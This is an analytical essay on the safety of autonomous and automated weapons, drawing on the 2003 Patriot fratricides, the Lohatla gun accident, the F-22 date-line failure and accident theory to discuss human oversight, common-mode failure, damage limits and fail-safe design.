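After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but they could not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, electromagnetic interference, probably caused by several Patriot radars working close together, produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready,"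 meaning only that they should prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically.

Hawley believes the Patriot's missile, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, searched for the non-existent ballistic missile and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot. Commanders had added a human step as a safeguard, but that step set off the launch because the officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do in automatic mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

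### What stopping the batteries achieved

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then forbade their crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews launched no more missiles during the invasion.

Scharre credits people with keeping two accidents from becoming many. He considers the F/A-18's loss too unusual to happen again, but the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a war with 60 Patriot batteries on the ground, and any aircraft with a dead transponder might have descended near one. In training, batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. On 25 March, two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile without killing anyone.

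No one can know how many aircraft the restrictions saved. Commanders imposed them after learning of a loss, whereas the operators at the consoles had stopped neither launch. The first restriction failed within about ten days. The second worked, but it left the batteries almost useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot down.

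Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable. (*Machine Failing* gives 25% of 12 engagements, apparently because it includes the F-16 incident.) But these were only two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, so even a crew determined to catch such errors would have had very little practice at it.

### The Black Hawks of 1994

People can also misidentify a target they see directly. On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq saw two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. All 26 people aboard died.

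The fighters had support from an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and a team of controllers. One controller on board knew who the Black Hawks were and had given them permission to enter the zone, but another, who was talking to the F-15s, never learned of it. Technology and Society cites a government investigation that found 130 human errors behind the accident.

An automatic weapon with access to the first controller's information might not have fired on the helicopters, but one that relied only on a camera could have made the same mistake as the pilots. As in the Tornado case, the people who fired lacked a fact that others on their own side had.

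### Why operators miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. An Army investigation found it in the Patriot units and criticised their culture of "trusting the system without question". The British board also noted that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Bode and Watts report that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision about the Tornado.

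The bias is hard to avoid when a machine is usually right. If 1 in 1,000 of the targets a system proposes is wrong and its operator reviews ten a day, the operator will encounter an error once every 100 days on average. Careful checking on the days in between will find nothing.

Suspicion has a cost too. Say the operator rejects 90% of wrong targets but also, out of caution, 1% of right ones. In 1,000 proposals that makes 0.9 correct refusals and about 10 mistaken ones, so roughly 11 refusals in 12 are mistakes. More generally, let *r* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the chance that the operator rejects a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the operator rejects a right one. If a wrong attack costs *W* and a missed threat costs *M*, the operator's check reduces the expected harm when

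*rcW* > (1 − *r*)*fM*.

With these figures, the check is worth having only if a wrong attack is at least 11 times as bad as a missed threat. That is easily true for a drone hunting trucks, because letting one truck go does an army little harm. It may not be true for a ship's crew facing a missile that could sink them. Hawley similarly warns about operators who trust the automation too little to let it work fast enough against a mass missile attack.

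Bored operators check less well. After the 2003 accidents, Major General Michael Vane at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air-defence school, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can stay that alert for long. People who only monitor a system notice trouble later than people who run it, and need time to understand the situation before they can act sensibly. They also lose their skills. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations where operators most need to step in are the hardest to train for.

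Decision time also matters, but the Patriot cases show that a few more seconds do not always help. ARI argues that the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, which would have made any human check meaningless. The Ministry of Defence, whose board had access to the witnesses and the flight recorder, puts the time at about one minute. That is long enough to reject a target if there is a reason to, but this crew had none. Waiting might still have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it once its flight path changed. A program instructed to hold fire for as long as it safely could might have achieved the same result without any human judgment.

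There is some evidence that people can make a system perform worse when time is short. Scharre notes that a chess player working with a computer can beat a computer alone in slow games. But when players have only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the human adds nothing and may introduce blunders.

### When oversight works

In most of the successful interventions, the person knew something that the machine had not taken into account. The F-15E crew had a current picture of a place that headquarters had chosen from coordinates. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, however, had only the computer's symbol and the missing IFF reply, both of which the computer had already used, so their approval added no new evidence.

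That extra knowledge can come from reasoning about the enemy rather than from a sensor. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre treats this as perhaps the most important case of a human fail-safe, though he grants that nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have responded to a warning.

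Petrov also had to be willing to refuse. Soviet doctrine required him to report the attack, and an officer who had learned to trust the system as Patriot crews did would probably have reported it. An operator needs the authority to refuse and must expect superiors to accept some refusals that turn out to be wrong. The F-15E officer, for instance, threw away an expensive weapon based on a few seconds of blurry video.

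Training can teach people when to doubt a machine. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know from experience where the system fails. Before 2003 the Army mostly drilled crews in procedures, but it has since taught trainees how to question the system's identifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their exercises. But as of 2017, Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

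Bode and Watts, who studied 28 air-defence systems, set similar conditions for human control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision. Bode and Watts want these conditions written into international law, but warn that even rigorous training has limits because automation has left operators with a small but extremely difficult role.

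C-RAM, a system that protects American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, combines automatic and human checks. A network of radars detects and tracks each incoming round. The computer draws a no-fire zone around every friendly aircraft, more precisely than a person could. An operator, who doesn't aim the gun, then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the attack.

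The Army designed C-RAM after the Patriot accidents, and Scharre considers it close to the ideal division of work between human and machine. If the computer loses track of a helicopter, the operator may know that one is about to land, and if the operator is tired, the automatic no-fire zones still work. However, the design alone is not evidence that operators catch anything. A crew that approved every shot would have the same clean record as a careful crew while the automatic check worked. A commander could test this by occasionally feeding false targets into the system during exercises and counting how many the operators refused.

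### Keep the person or certify the weapon?

Scharre accepts that machines may become more accurate than people at many tasks in war. He still argues for a human fail-safe because a machine has no instructions for failures that nobody foresaw. If a person must approve each attack, he says, one failure does not automatically lead to the next, much as a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading before a sudden fall spreads.

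Cummings, in Technology and Society, thinks the last few seconds before a strike are a poor time to rely on human control. A pilot about to release a bomb is busy, under stress and possibly under fire. Even with perfect attention, a person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. She would put human control at two earlier points. First, senior people would decide which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Then engineers would have to prove, before anyone uses the weapon, that it identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people would in similar circumstances. If a weapon passes, she argues, there is an obligation to use it. She would also end the legal protection that American weapons makers have against claims over battlefield accidents.

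Cummings and Scharre disagree less than they seem to. They differ over a future weapon that outperforms people in tests. Cummings would let it attack on its own, while Scharre would still want someone able to stop it, because a weapon can make fewer mistakes than people on average and yet do more harm when it fails. But in 2019 Cummings thought computer vision was far too unreliable for moving targets, and that people had to keep that job for the time being. Her example of a weapon that already qualified to attack on its own was the Tomahawk cruise missile, which is not autonomous by Scharre's definition. It attacks fixed, well-mapped targets that people have chosen in advance.

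The historical cases give each of them trouble. Human approval did nothing for the Tornado or the Black Hawks, which counts against relying on a fail-safe. But the people who picked the Chinese embassy had time, staff and a review process, all of which Cummings recommends, and they still chose the wrong building. Nor did testing protect the Tornado, since the tests had found the flaw and the Army used the system anyway. Certification would have helped only if the certifiers had had the power to keep Patriot out of the war. (How to test a weapon against a human standard is a separate difficulty, which Cummings acknowledged nobody had solved.)

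Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that the decisive mistakes come long before the attack or the final test. The American military has mostly bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors finish the specification before they start the design, and the design before they build. Soldiers try the product near the end, when it is slow and expensive to fix any confusing controls or wrong assumptions the designers may have made about how soldiers would use it. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings, but the Army fielded it because the money was already spent.

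After the 2003 accidents, the Army's researchers began the Patriot Vigilance Project to find out why crews had not been more alert. In the end they warned against blaming the crews too much, and pointed to design decisions made years earlier. Ding finds the same pattern in the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision. The crew had been confused about which touch-screen station was controlling the ship. The Navy had modernised the controls without consulting its own experts in human factors, and crews it surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones.

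Ding contrasts this with the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users from the start, and when it began to fail under the load, they fixed it within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was a single operation, and a flight scheduler is very different from a missile battery.

Ding's theory best explains faults that people knew about but didn't fix, such as Patriot's poor IFF. It fits the F/A-18 less well, because the false track would have been hard to discover during development. Ding also doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better in 2003, given how little time and information they had. Hawley gives more weight to expertise but agrees with Ding about procurement. A better interface would have made the officer's mistake less likely, for example by warning that the order to make launchers ready would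 cause them to fire.

### Proposals and objections in 2026

The argument has become more urgent as software proposes targets faster. In its April 2026 paper, ARI describes reports that AI helped American forces choose targets in Iran faster than human planners could have. ARI says it is unclear whether analysts could properly assess the recommendations. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. It cites research, some of it on drivers, suggesting that people can hardly grasp a situation in under three seconds and gain little after seven.

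A five-second delay would stop operators from approving targets as fast as they can tap. It would not have saved the Tornado, whose attackers had about a minute, or the F/A-18, whose attackers misunderstood their own order. ARI would also let commanders waive the rule when a mission required it and would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, which might well include Patriot. It calls the rule a minimum and says that operators also need training and a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation.

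ARI's second proposal is close to Cummings's. Before the Pentagon buys an AI system, the maker would have to document what data it was trained on, how it fails and where it shouldn't be used. Such a document could have helped a Patriot crew in 2003 if it had listed misidentifying friendly aircraft as a known failure.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues from his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

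Ramos thinks that AI might have helped him by comparing the reports and pointing out contradictions, but that it should not make the decision in close combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart takes a judgment of intent that more data and computing power will not provide. His own case fits this argument awkwardly, because human judgment failed in it. Three sources agreed, but each may have been influenced by the expectation that the enemy was near. He learned of the error from a panicked radio call, which presumably also ended the firing. A weapon without a communications link would not have received that call.

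Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean, high altitude or well-organised airspace. They are safer to use there than on a city street, but the airliners shot down over Hormuz and Tehran were both in organised airspace, on routes air traffic controllers had approved.

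## How one error becomes many wrong attacks

A machine gun sometimes keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger, which soldiers call a *runaway gun*. Normally a small metal part called the sear catches the moving parts and stops them. If the sear is too worn to hold them, each shot's recoil loads and fires the next round until the ammunition runs out. The gunner has to keep the barrel pointed somewhere safe until someone breaks the ammunition belt.

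In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre, a former infantryman, compares a failing autonomous weapon to a runaway gun, which keeps firing by itself. While on patrol in Afghanistan, he heard about one at his outpost. A soldier had tried to take apart a light machine gun without unloading it, and the sear came out with the pistol grip. The gun fired into the far wall until someone broke the ammunition belt, but nobody died.

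That gun fired wherever it happened to point, but an autonomous weapon would aim. If it mistook an ambulance for an army truck, it would search for more ambulances to attack. It would not stop on its own, because it couldn't recognize its error. "The machine doesn't know it's making a mistake," Hawley, the psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents, told Scharre.

### The runaway gun at Lohatla

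On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. Their crews were firing at ground targets. The gun at the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew fired again, the gun swung left, towards the other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured, according to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007).

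Accounts of the burst differ. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the minister told parliament the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. An early newspaper report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), describes hundreds of shells and empty magazines. Both the newspaper report and Scharre describe an officer who risked her life to stop the gun, which is hard to fit into two seconds. If either of the minister's figures is right, the burst ended before anyone could have done much about it.

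People first suspected the software, because South Africa had automated these guns. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on the upgrades in the 1990s, told the news site ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers had put a steel pole on each side of the gun and tied a rope between the poles to keep it from swinging, but it knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control.

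A military board of inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive (Semono, *Lekota*, 2008). The police also ruled out a software fault. This fits the minister's account that the crews had set their guns to manual, a mode in which they aim the barrel and then clamp it in position. Scharre also thinks the cause was mechanical, and stresses that the gun was not an autonomous weapon.

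Young replied that the gun's end-stops appeared to have been missing. These would have kept it within its permitted arc and cut its power if it started to turn further. His objection is good even if the board was right, because a broken connection may explain why the gun swung but not why nothing stopped it. An opposition member of parliament later raised much the same point, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. The full findings were still unpublished then.

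### How far the damage can go

Scharre defines a weapon's *damage potential* as the harm it could do before someone corrects it. He says this depends on how dangerous each attack is, how fast the weapon attacks, how long correction takes, how much ammunition the weapon carries and how large an area it can reach. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs and the range to cross an ocean has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

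Three of these factors give a simple upper limit. If a weapon carries enough ammunition for *A* attacks, makes *r* attacks a second and runs for *T* seconds between its first wrong attack and its correction, the number of wrong attacks *N* satisfies

*N* ≤ min(*A*, *rT*),

with *rT* rounded up to a whole attack. A weapon with 20 shots that attacks every 10 seconds can make at most three wrong attacks if someone stops it after 30 seconds. If nobody stops it, it can make 20, and it will run out of ammunition in a little over three minutes.

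The formula also shows which changes would help. For the weapon that someone stops after 30 seconds, carrying 10 shots instead of 20 makes no difference, but stopping it after 10 seconds would cut the limit from three attacks to one. For the weapon that nobody can stop, only the ammunition limits the number of attacks. The same is true of the first weapon if it attacks once a second, because it would fire all 20 shots before an operator who needs 30 seconds to react could stop it.

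The most harm a weapon could do is the number of attacks it can make multiplied by the harm each could do. The actual harm may be much lower, because the weapon also has to find things to attack by mistake. It may find none in an empty desert, but over a city it could use every munition it carries. This is also why Scharre considers a weapon that targets people more dangerous to civilians than one that targets only tanks or radars.

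A failing weapon can also do harm without firing. John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, suggested to Scharre that an armed machine that doesn't respond to commands would be like a mad guard dog. Nobody could safely go near it, so people would lose access to the area around it.

### Four weapons with the same faulty seeker

Scharre illustrates damage potential with four weapons that attack radars. Two are real. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its aircrew chose, and Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for one. The other two are imaginary drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One sends its controller a picture of each target and waits for approval, while the other attacks without approval. All four could use the same seeker (the sensor and software that find the target). Scharre asks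 what would happen if that seeker mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

This comparison uses invented figures. Each weapon comes across a wrong target at random, once every five hours on average. The drones fly for eight hours with six missiles each, and the controller refuses nine out of ten wrong targets.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Chance of at least one wrong attack | Most wrong attacks by one weapon |
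|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 1.5% | 1 |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 39% | 1 |
| Drone with human approval | 8 hours | 15% | 1, if the controller then stops it |
| Drone without human approval | 8 hours | 80% | 6 |

HARM's real risk would probably be lower still, because its seeker searches only a small area for a short time. A Harpy can also make at most one wrong attack, but it is far more likely to make one. A crew that learns of a mistake can stop launching either weapon. However, it may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air, so 20 launched together could make 20 wrong attacks.

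The result for the drone that needs human approval depends heavily on the controller. A controller who approved everything would raise the chance of a wrong attack from 15% to 80%, the same as for the drone that attacks by itself. To reject a wrong target, the controller needs a picture clear enough to show, say, a civilian building. Without one, the controller would have no more evidence than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Even a careless controller would be better than none, because news of the first wrong strike might arrive before the second.

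Scharre also points out that commanders would use the two autonomous weapons differently. A Harpy can't be recovered, so launching one already amounts to a decision to attack. Because a drone can return, it is tempting to send one on patrol during a crisis, before fighting has begun. If the drone then finds a real enemy radar and destroys it, it may have started a war even though its seeker worked perfectly. The formula counts this as a single wrong attack because it measures only the number of wrong attacks, not their consequences.

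### When every copy has the same flaw

Armies seldom use one weapon at a time, and weapons that share a flaw can fail at once or in the same way. This is called *common-mode failure*. Engineers use the term more broadly for any case in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent systems. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had backup generators in case it lost mains power and 30-foot walls to keep out floods. In 2011, one earthquake both cut the power and sent waves of more than 40 feet over the walls, which flooded 12 of the 13 generators.

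Suppose each of 1,000 weapons has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. On average one fails per day, whether the failures are independent or all come from one flaw. But independent failures would rarely exceed five in a day, while a flaw that makes all the weapons fail together would cause 1,000 failures in a single day, about once every 1,000 days.

| Source of the risk | Average failures | Chance that none fail | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
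|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 | 37% | about 1 in 9 million | practically zero |
| One-tenth from a shared flaw | 1 | 41% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Entirely from a shared flaw | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since real weapons have both kinds of fault, but even there the shared flaw accounts for almost all the risk of a disaster. If each weapon had 20 shots and nobody could stop it, the weapons could make 20,000 wrong attacks on the worst day. An army that looked only at its daily record might prefer the weapons in the bottom row, because they would usually go for years without a failure.

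Scharre contrasts this with human error, since thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Hawley told him that where one person had fired on friendly forces, another in the same position might not have. This is true up to a point, but soldiers share training, manuals and equipment. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same computer, so their errors would have been less independent than Scharre implies.

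Weapons that share a flaw fail at the same moment only if they also meet its trigger at the same moment. The F-22 fighters that malfunctioned in February 2007 had crossed the international date line at the same time because they were flying together from Hawaii to Japan. Scharre's account of eight aircraft whose computers all shut down comes from a retired general's remarks on CNN. Time magazine reported that Air Force officials described less drastic faults in satellite navigation and communications. FlightGlobal reported that there were 12 aircraft and that the Air Force would not discuss whether the date line was the cause.

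The Honolulu Advertiser reported that several pilots tried and failed to restart their systems. None of the fighters could reliably navigate for the others, because they all ran the same software. The fighters followed their refuelling tankers, a different type of aircraft, back to Hawaii.

### When a shared repair helps

The F-22 case also supports the best reply to worries about common-mode failure, which is that a shared flaw needs only one repair. A pilot contacted the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, during the flight. Engineers found the fault within hours, and Lockheed had a software correction within 48 hours. About a week after the failure, ten F-22s landed in Japan without trouble, according to the Air Force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007). If each aircraft had developed a different fault, engineers would have had to find each one separately. Human crews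 can't be updated like software, so an army that discovers a bad habit in its crews must retrain them all.

A repair helps less if many weapons have already met the trigger by the time it is ready. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones with a flaw that makes each one attack the wrong target. If it launches ten a day and discovers the problem on the first evening, it can ground the other 990 while engineers fix the flaw. If it launches all 1,000 on the first morning, the fix will come too late for any of them, unless someone can stop them over a working link.

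The repair also has to reach every weapon that has the error. The software that corrected the Patriot's clock reached Dhahran a day too late. An update can also introduce a new flaw, which a fast network can spread to every weapon overnight.

None of this works unless someone reports the first failure. At Lohatla, the board learned that the same kind of pin had already broken on a similar gun in another country. The manufacturer had not told South Africa or explained how to correct or prevent the fault. After the accident, inspectors checked the army's 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten. The army had stopped firing all its 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a reply in parliament published by the monitoring site People's Assembly. That was a sensible response to a flaw the guns shared, and an earlier warning might have prompted it before anyone died.

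### Are such accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their owners are. These technologies are complex, so small faults in separate parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning one step follows another too quickly or rigidly for people to recover from a fault. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

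His classic case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open. The light that should have shown the valve was stuck also failed, and a third of the cooling water escaped.

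All of this took 13 seconds. The operators faced about 2,000 alarms and needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor and preventable, but Perrow argues that nobody could have listed every combination of such faults in advance, and that the operators could not understand this one quickly enough to stop it.

In the formula, complexity increases *T* because operators take longer to work out what is wrong, and tight coupling increases *r*. In Scharre's view, removing the person who must approve each attack removes slack from the system.

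Opposing machines can also trigger each other's actions. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost almost 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators blamed an automated sale that set off other companies' trading programs, though later investigators disputed this and suspected market manipulation as well. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. Scharre fears that autonomous weapons on two sides of a war could set each other off in the same way, with no equivalent of an exchange to stop them.

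Perrow's argument is stronger when a system runs often. A system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter would make about 100 such attacks over a million encounters. A Pentagon advisory board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft in 2003. They still shot down two, although their error rate per observation must have been far lower than 1 in 10,000.

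The weakness of Perrow's theory is that it gives no accident rate. An accident that is "inevitable over a long enough time" could happen next month or in 300 years, and a commander needs to know which. The theory also covers fewer accidents than people tend to assume. Bourrier (2011) notes that it applies to very few and that Perrow himself was restrictive about which ones qualified. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 looks like a good example, because radar interference, a misunderstood order and an automatic launch combined in a way that nobody expected. The Tornado fits less well, since the Army already knew about Patriot's main faults and could have corrected them. It doesn't take a theory of complex interactions to explain a broken pin at Lohatla or a missing rule in the F-22's software.

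Other researchers, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* train constantly, worry about failure even when all is going well, and investigate near misses as if they were accidents. Scharre's main military example is the U.S. submarine force. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a strict program of checks on design, materials and construction. In the next 40 years the Navy lost one submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

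The crews of American Aegis warships also changed their habits after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988. When Scharre wrote his book 30 years later, they had not had a similar accident. Only the captain may authorise the ship's automatic firing modes. In a demonstration that Scharre watched, an officer kept a hand on the key that cuts power to the missiles and turned it back to safe immediately after each launch, which limited the computer to one attack at a time.

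It is hard to tell how much the habits explain. According to Bourrier, the researchers decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable, so the good records they found are weak evidence about what caused them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that this research's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. They also find Perrow's theory unsatisfactory and call for an approach that treats safety as a property of the whole system.

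Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two schools against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the high-reliability school to explain the record better, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. But he found a long series of close calls and reluctantly sided with Perrow. In 1979, for example, a training tape left in a warning computer led officers to believe for a time that a Soviet attack was under way. A defender of the high-reliability school could answer that people caught this error and the others. Sagan's evidence therefore supports the claim that errors were common better than the claim that a catastrophe was inevitable.

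Both schools suggest that autonomous weapons are hard to make safe. High-reliability organisations learn by running the same system every day, but most armies spend most of their time at peace and cannot rehearse everything a war will bring. Armies also face enemies who look for faults and exploit them, which nuclear plants normally don't. Most importantly, the people who make these organisations reliable are absent while a fully autonomous weapon is working. They can prepare it beforehand and study what it did afterwards, but they can't intervene after the first shot.

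Scharre concludes that militaries should ask how much damage a weapon could do when it fails, and whether they can accept it. He calls the argument that people make mistakes too a "red herring". That goes too far, because the total harm also depends on how often a weapon fails. If the 20-shot weapon makes three wrong attacks per failure under supervision and 20 without it, the unsupervised version does less harm on average if it fails less than 15% as often. Such a weapon may be possible. But when Scharre asked Captain Galluch, a former Aegis commander with three decades of experience, how he would feel about an uncrewed Aegis ship that fired automatically, Galluch had to think before answering. He said the Navy would have to "build a little, test a little" and should expect another accident like that of the *Vincennes* at first.

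## How a failing weapon is made harmless

Engineers can influence what a weapon does when it fails, even if some failures are unavoidable. In a *fail-safe* design, a fault or a loss of contact puts the system in a *safe state*, the condition in which it does the least harm. Scharre uses "fail-safe" for a person who stops a bad attack, but a fail-safe device works with nobody present.

Railway signals are the classic example. A weak electric current runs through the rails to a relay, which can hold the signal at green only while the current flows. When a train enters that stretch of track, its axles short-circuit the rails, the relay loses current and the signal turns red. A broken rail, a snapped wire or a flat battery also cuts the current, so these faults stop trains too. Because green depends on a continuous current, the designers didn't have to foresee each fault.

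A safe state may stay safe only while something else keeps working. Many nuclear reactors, for example, use electromagnets to hold their control rods above the fuel. If the power fails, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction. But the fuel keeps producing heat for days and still needs cooling, which is why the flood at Fukushima led to meltdowns in reactors that had already shut down.

Weapons are harder to make fail-safe, because their safe state changes as they move from the storeroom to the battlefield.

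| Stage | Safe state | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and transport | Cannot explode, even if someone drops it | Locks in the fuze |
| Launch | Cannot explode until it is clear of its own crew | Arming delay |
| Flight | Attacks nothing outside set limits, or comes down on empty ground | Limits on time, area and number of attacks; abort command |
| After a miss | Stops, without turning back | Torpedo cut-outs, self-destruction |
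| After the war | Gone, or unable to explode when someone touches it | Self-destruction, self-neutralisation, self-deactivation, clearance |

A safeguard that works at one stage of a weapon's life can be dangerous at another. A self-destruct mechanism that safely destroys a missile over an empty sea would be disastrous if it went off in a ship's magazine. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) explains that the U.S. military therefore reviews a weapon's safety over its whole life, including storage, handling and transport. Hall, who analysed autonomy for the Joint Staff, thinks the record of automatic defensive guns and missiles already shows a need for safeguards against civilian deaths and friendly fire.

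### Two signs of a real launch

A fuze is the part that sets off a weapon's explosive. In a typical artillery shell, it keeps a small, sensitive detonator out of line with the main charge, so that if the detonator goes off by accident, a metal wall absorbs the blast. Two locks hold the detonator there. The acceleration of firing, thousands of times that of gravity, releases one lock, and the shell's rapid spin releases the other. A shell that falls off a truck or rolls down a hill doesn't undergo both, so its detonator stays out of line.

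The American design standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features that unlock under different physical conditions. The chance that a fuze arms or fires before the launch sequence starts must be no more than one in a million. If two independent features each unlocked by mistake in one accident in 1,000, both would unlock in one accident in a million. After launch, a delay keeps the weapon unarmed until it is a safe distance from the people who fired it.

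Both locks can open if an accident closely resembles a launch. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* describes the views of Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Navy secretary who wants autonomous systems to have safeguards from the start, modeled on those of nuclear weapons. The article mentions the accidental dropping of two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, neither of which detonated. In January 1961, the B-52 bomber carrying them broke up in the air near Goldsboro. The break-up pulled out one bomb's safety pins much as a deliberate release would have. That bomb's parachute opened, and it went through most of its arming steps. A single switch in the cockpit-controlled circuit, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

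People can also defeat two safeguards by skipping each one because they trust the other. On 29 July 1967, a stray electrical surge launched a rocket across the deck of the American aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal*. The crew had been plugging in the rockets' firing cables earlier than the rules allowed, relying on a safety pin to block the current, but on this rocket the pin was out. The warhead did not explode, because the rocket had not flown far enough for its fuze to arm. But the rocket tore open an aircraft's fuel tank, the burning fuel set off bombs nearby, and 134 people died.

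A fuze does not protect against a wrong target. When an automatic battery fires at an airliner, the munition accelerates and flies normally, so the fuze arms as designed.

### Limits on time, area and number

A commander can limit a weapon in advance by giving it an expiry time, a permitted area or a maximum number of attacks. These limits work without a communications link or an attentive operator, so they are especially useful for weapons that nobody can supervise.

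The most dependable way to limit the number of attacks a weapon can make is to load less ammunition. A drone with two missiles cannot make a third attack, even if the software that counts its attacks has a bug. The drawback is that the drone can also destroy at most two real targets.

A time limit protects against a weapon that outlives its purpose, such as one still searching for targets after a ceasefire. Danzig's example is Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment and, according to Breaking Defense, had a built-in shutdown date. By that date, in June 2012, Stuxnet had been loose for at least two years and had reached many thousands of computers outside its target, though it did little harm there because it attacked only a particular arrangement of industrial machinery.

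Time limits are often too long to stop a fast weapon. A half-hour limit makes no difference if the weapon runs out of ammunition in three minutes. A timer can also fail, for example by restarting from zero after a power interruption, which gives the weapon its full time again. Running out of fuel is a cruder limit, but it doesn't depend on a clock.

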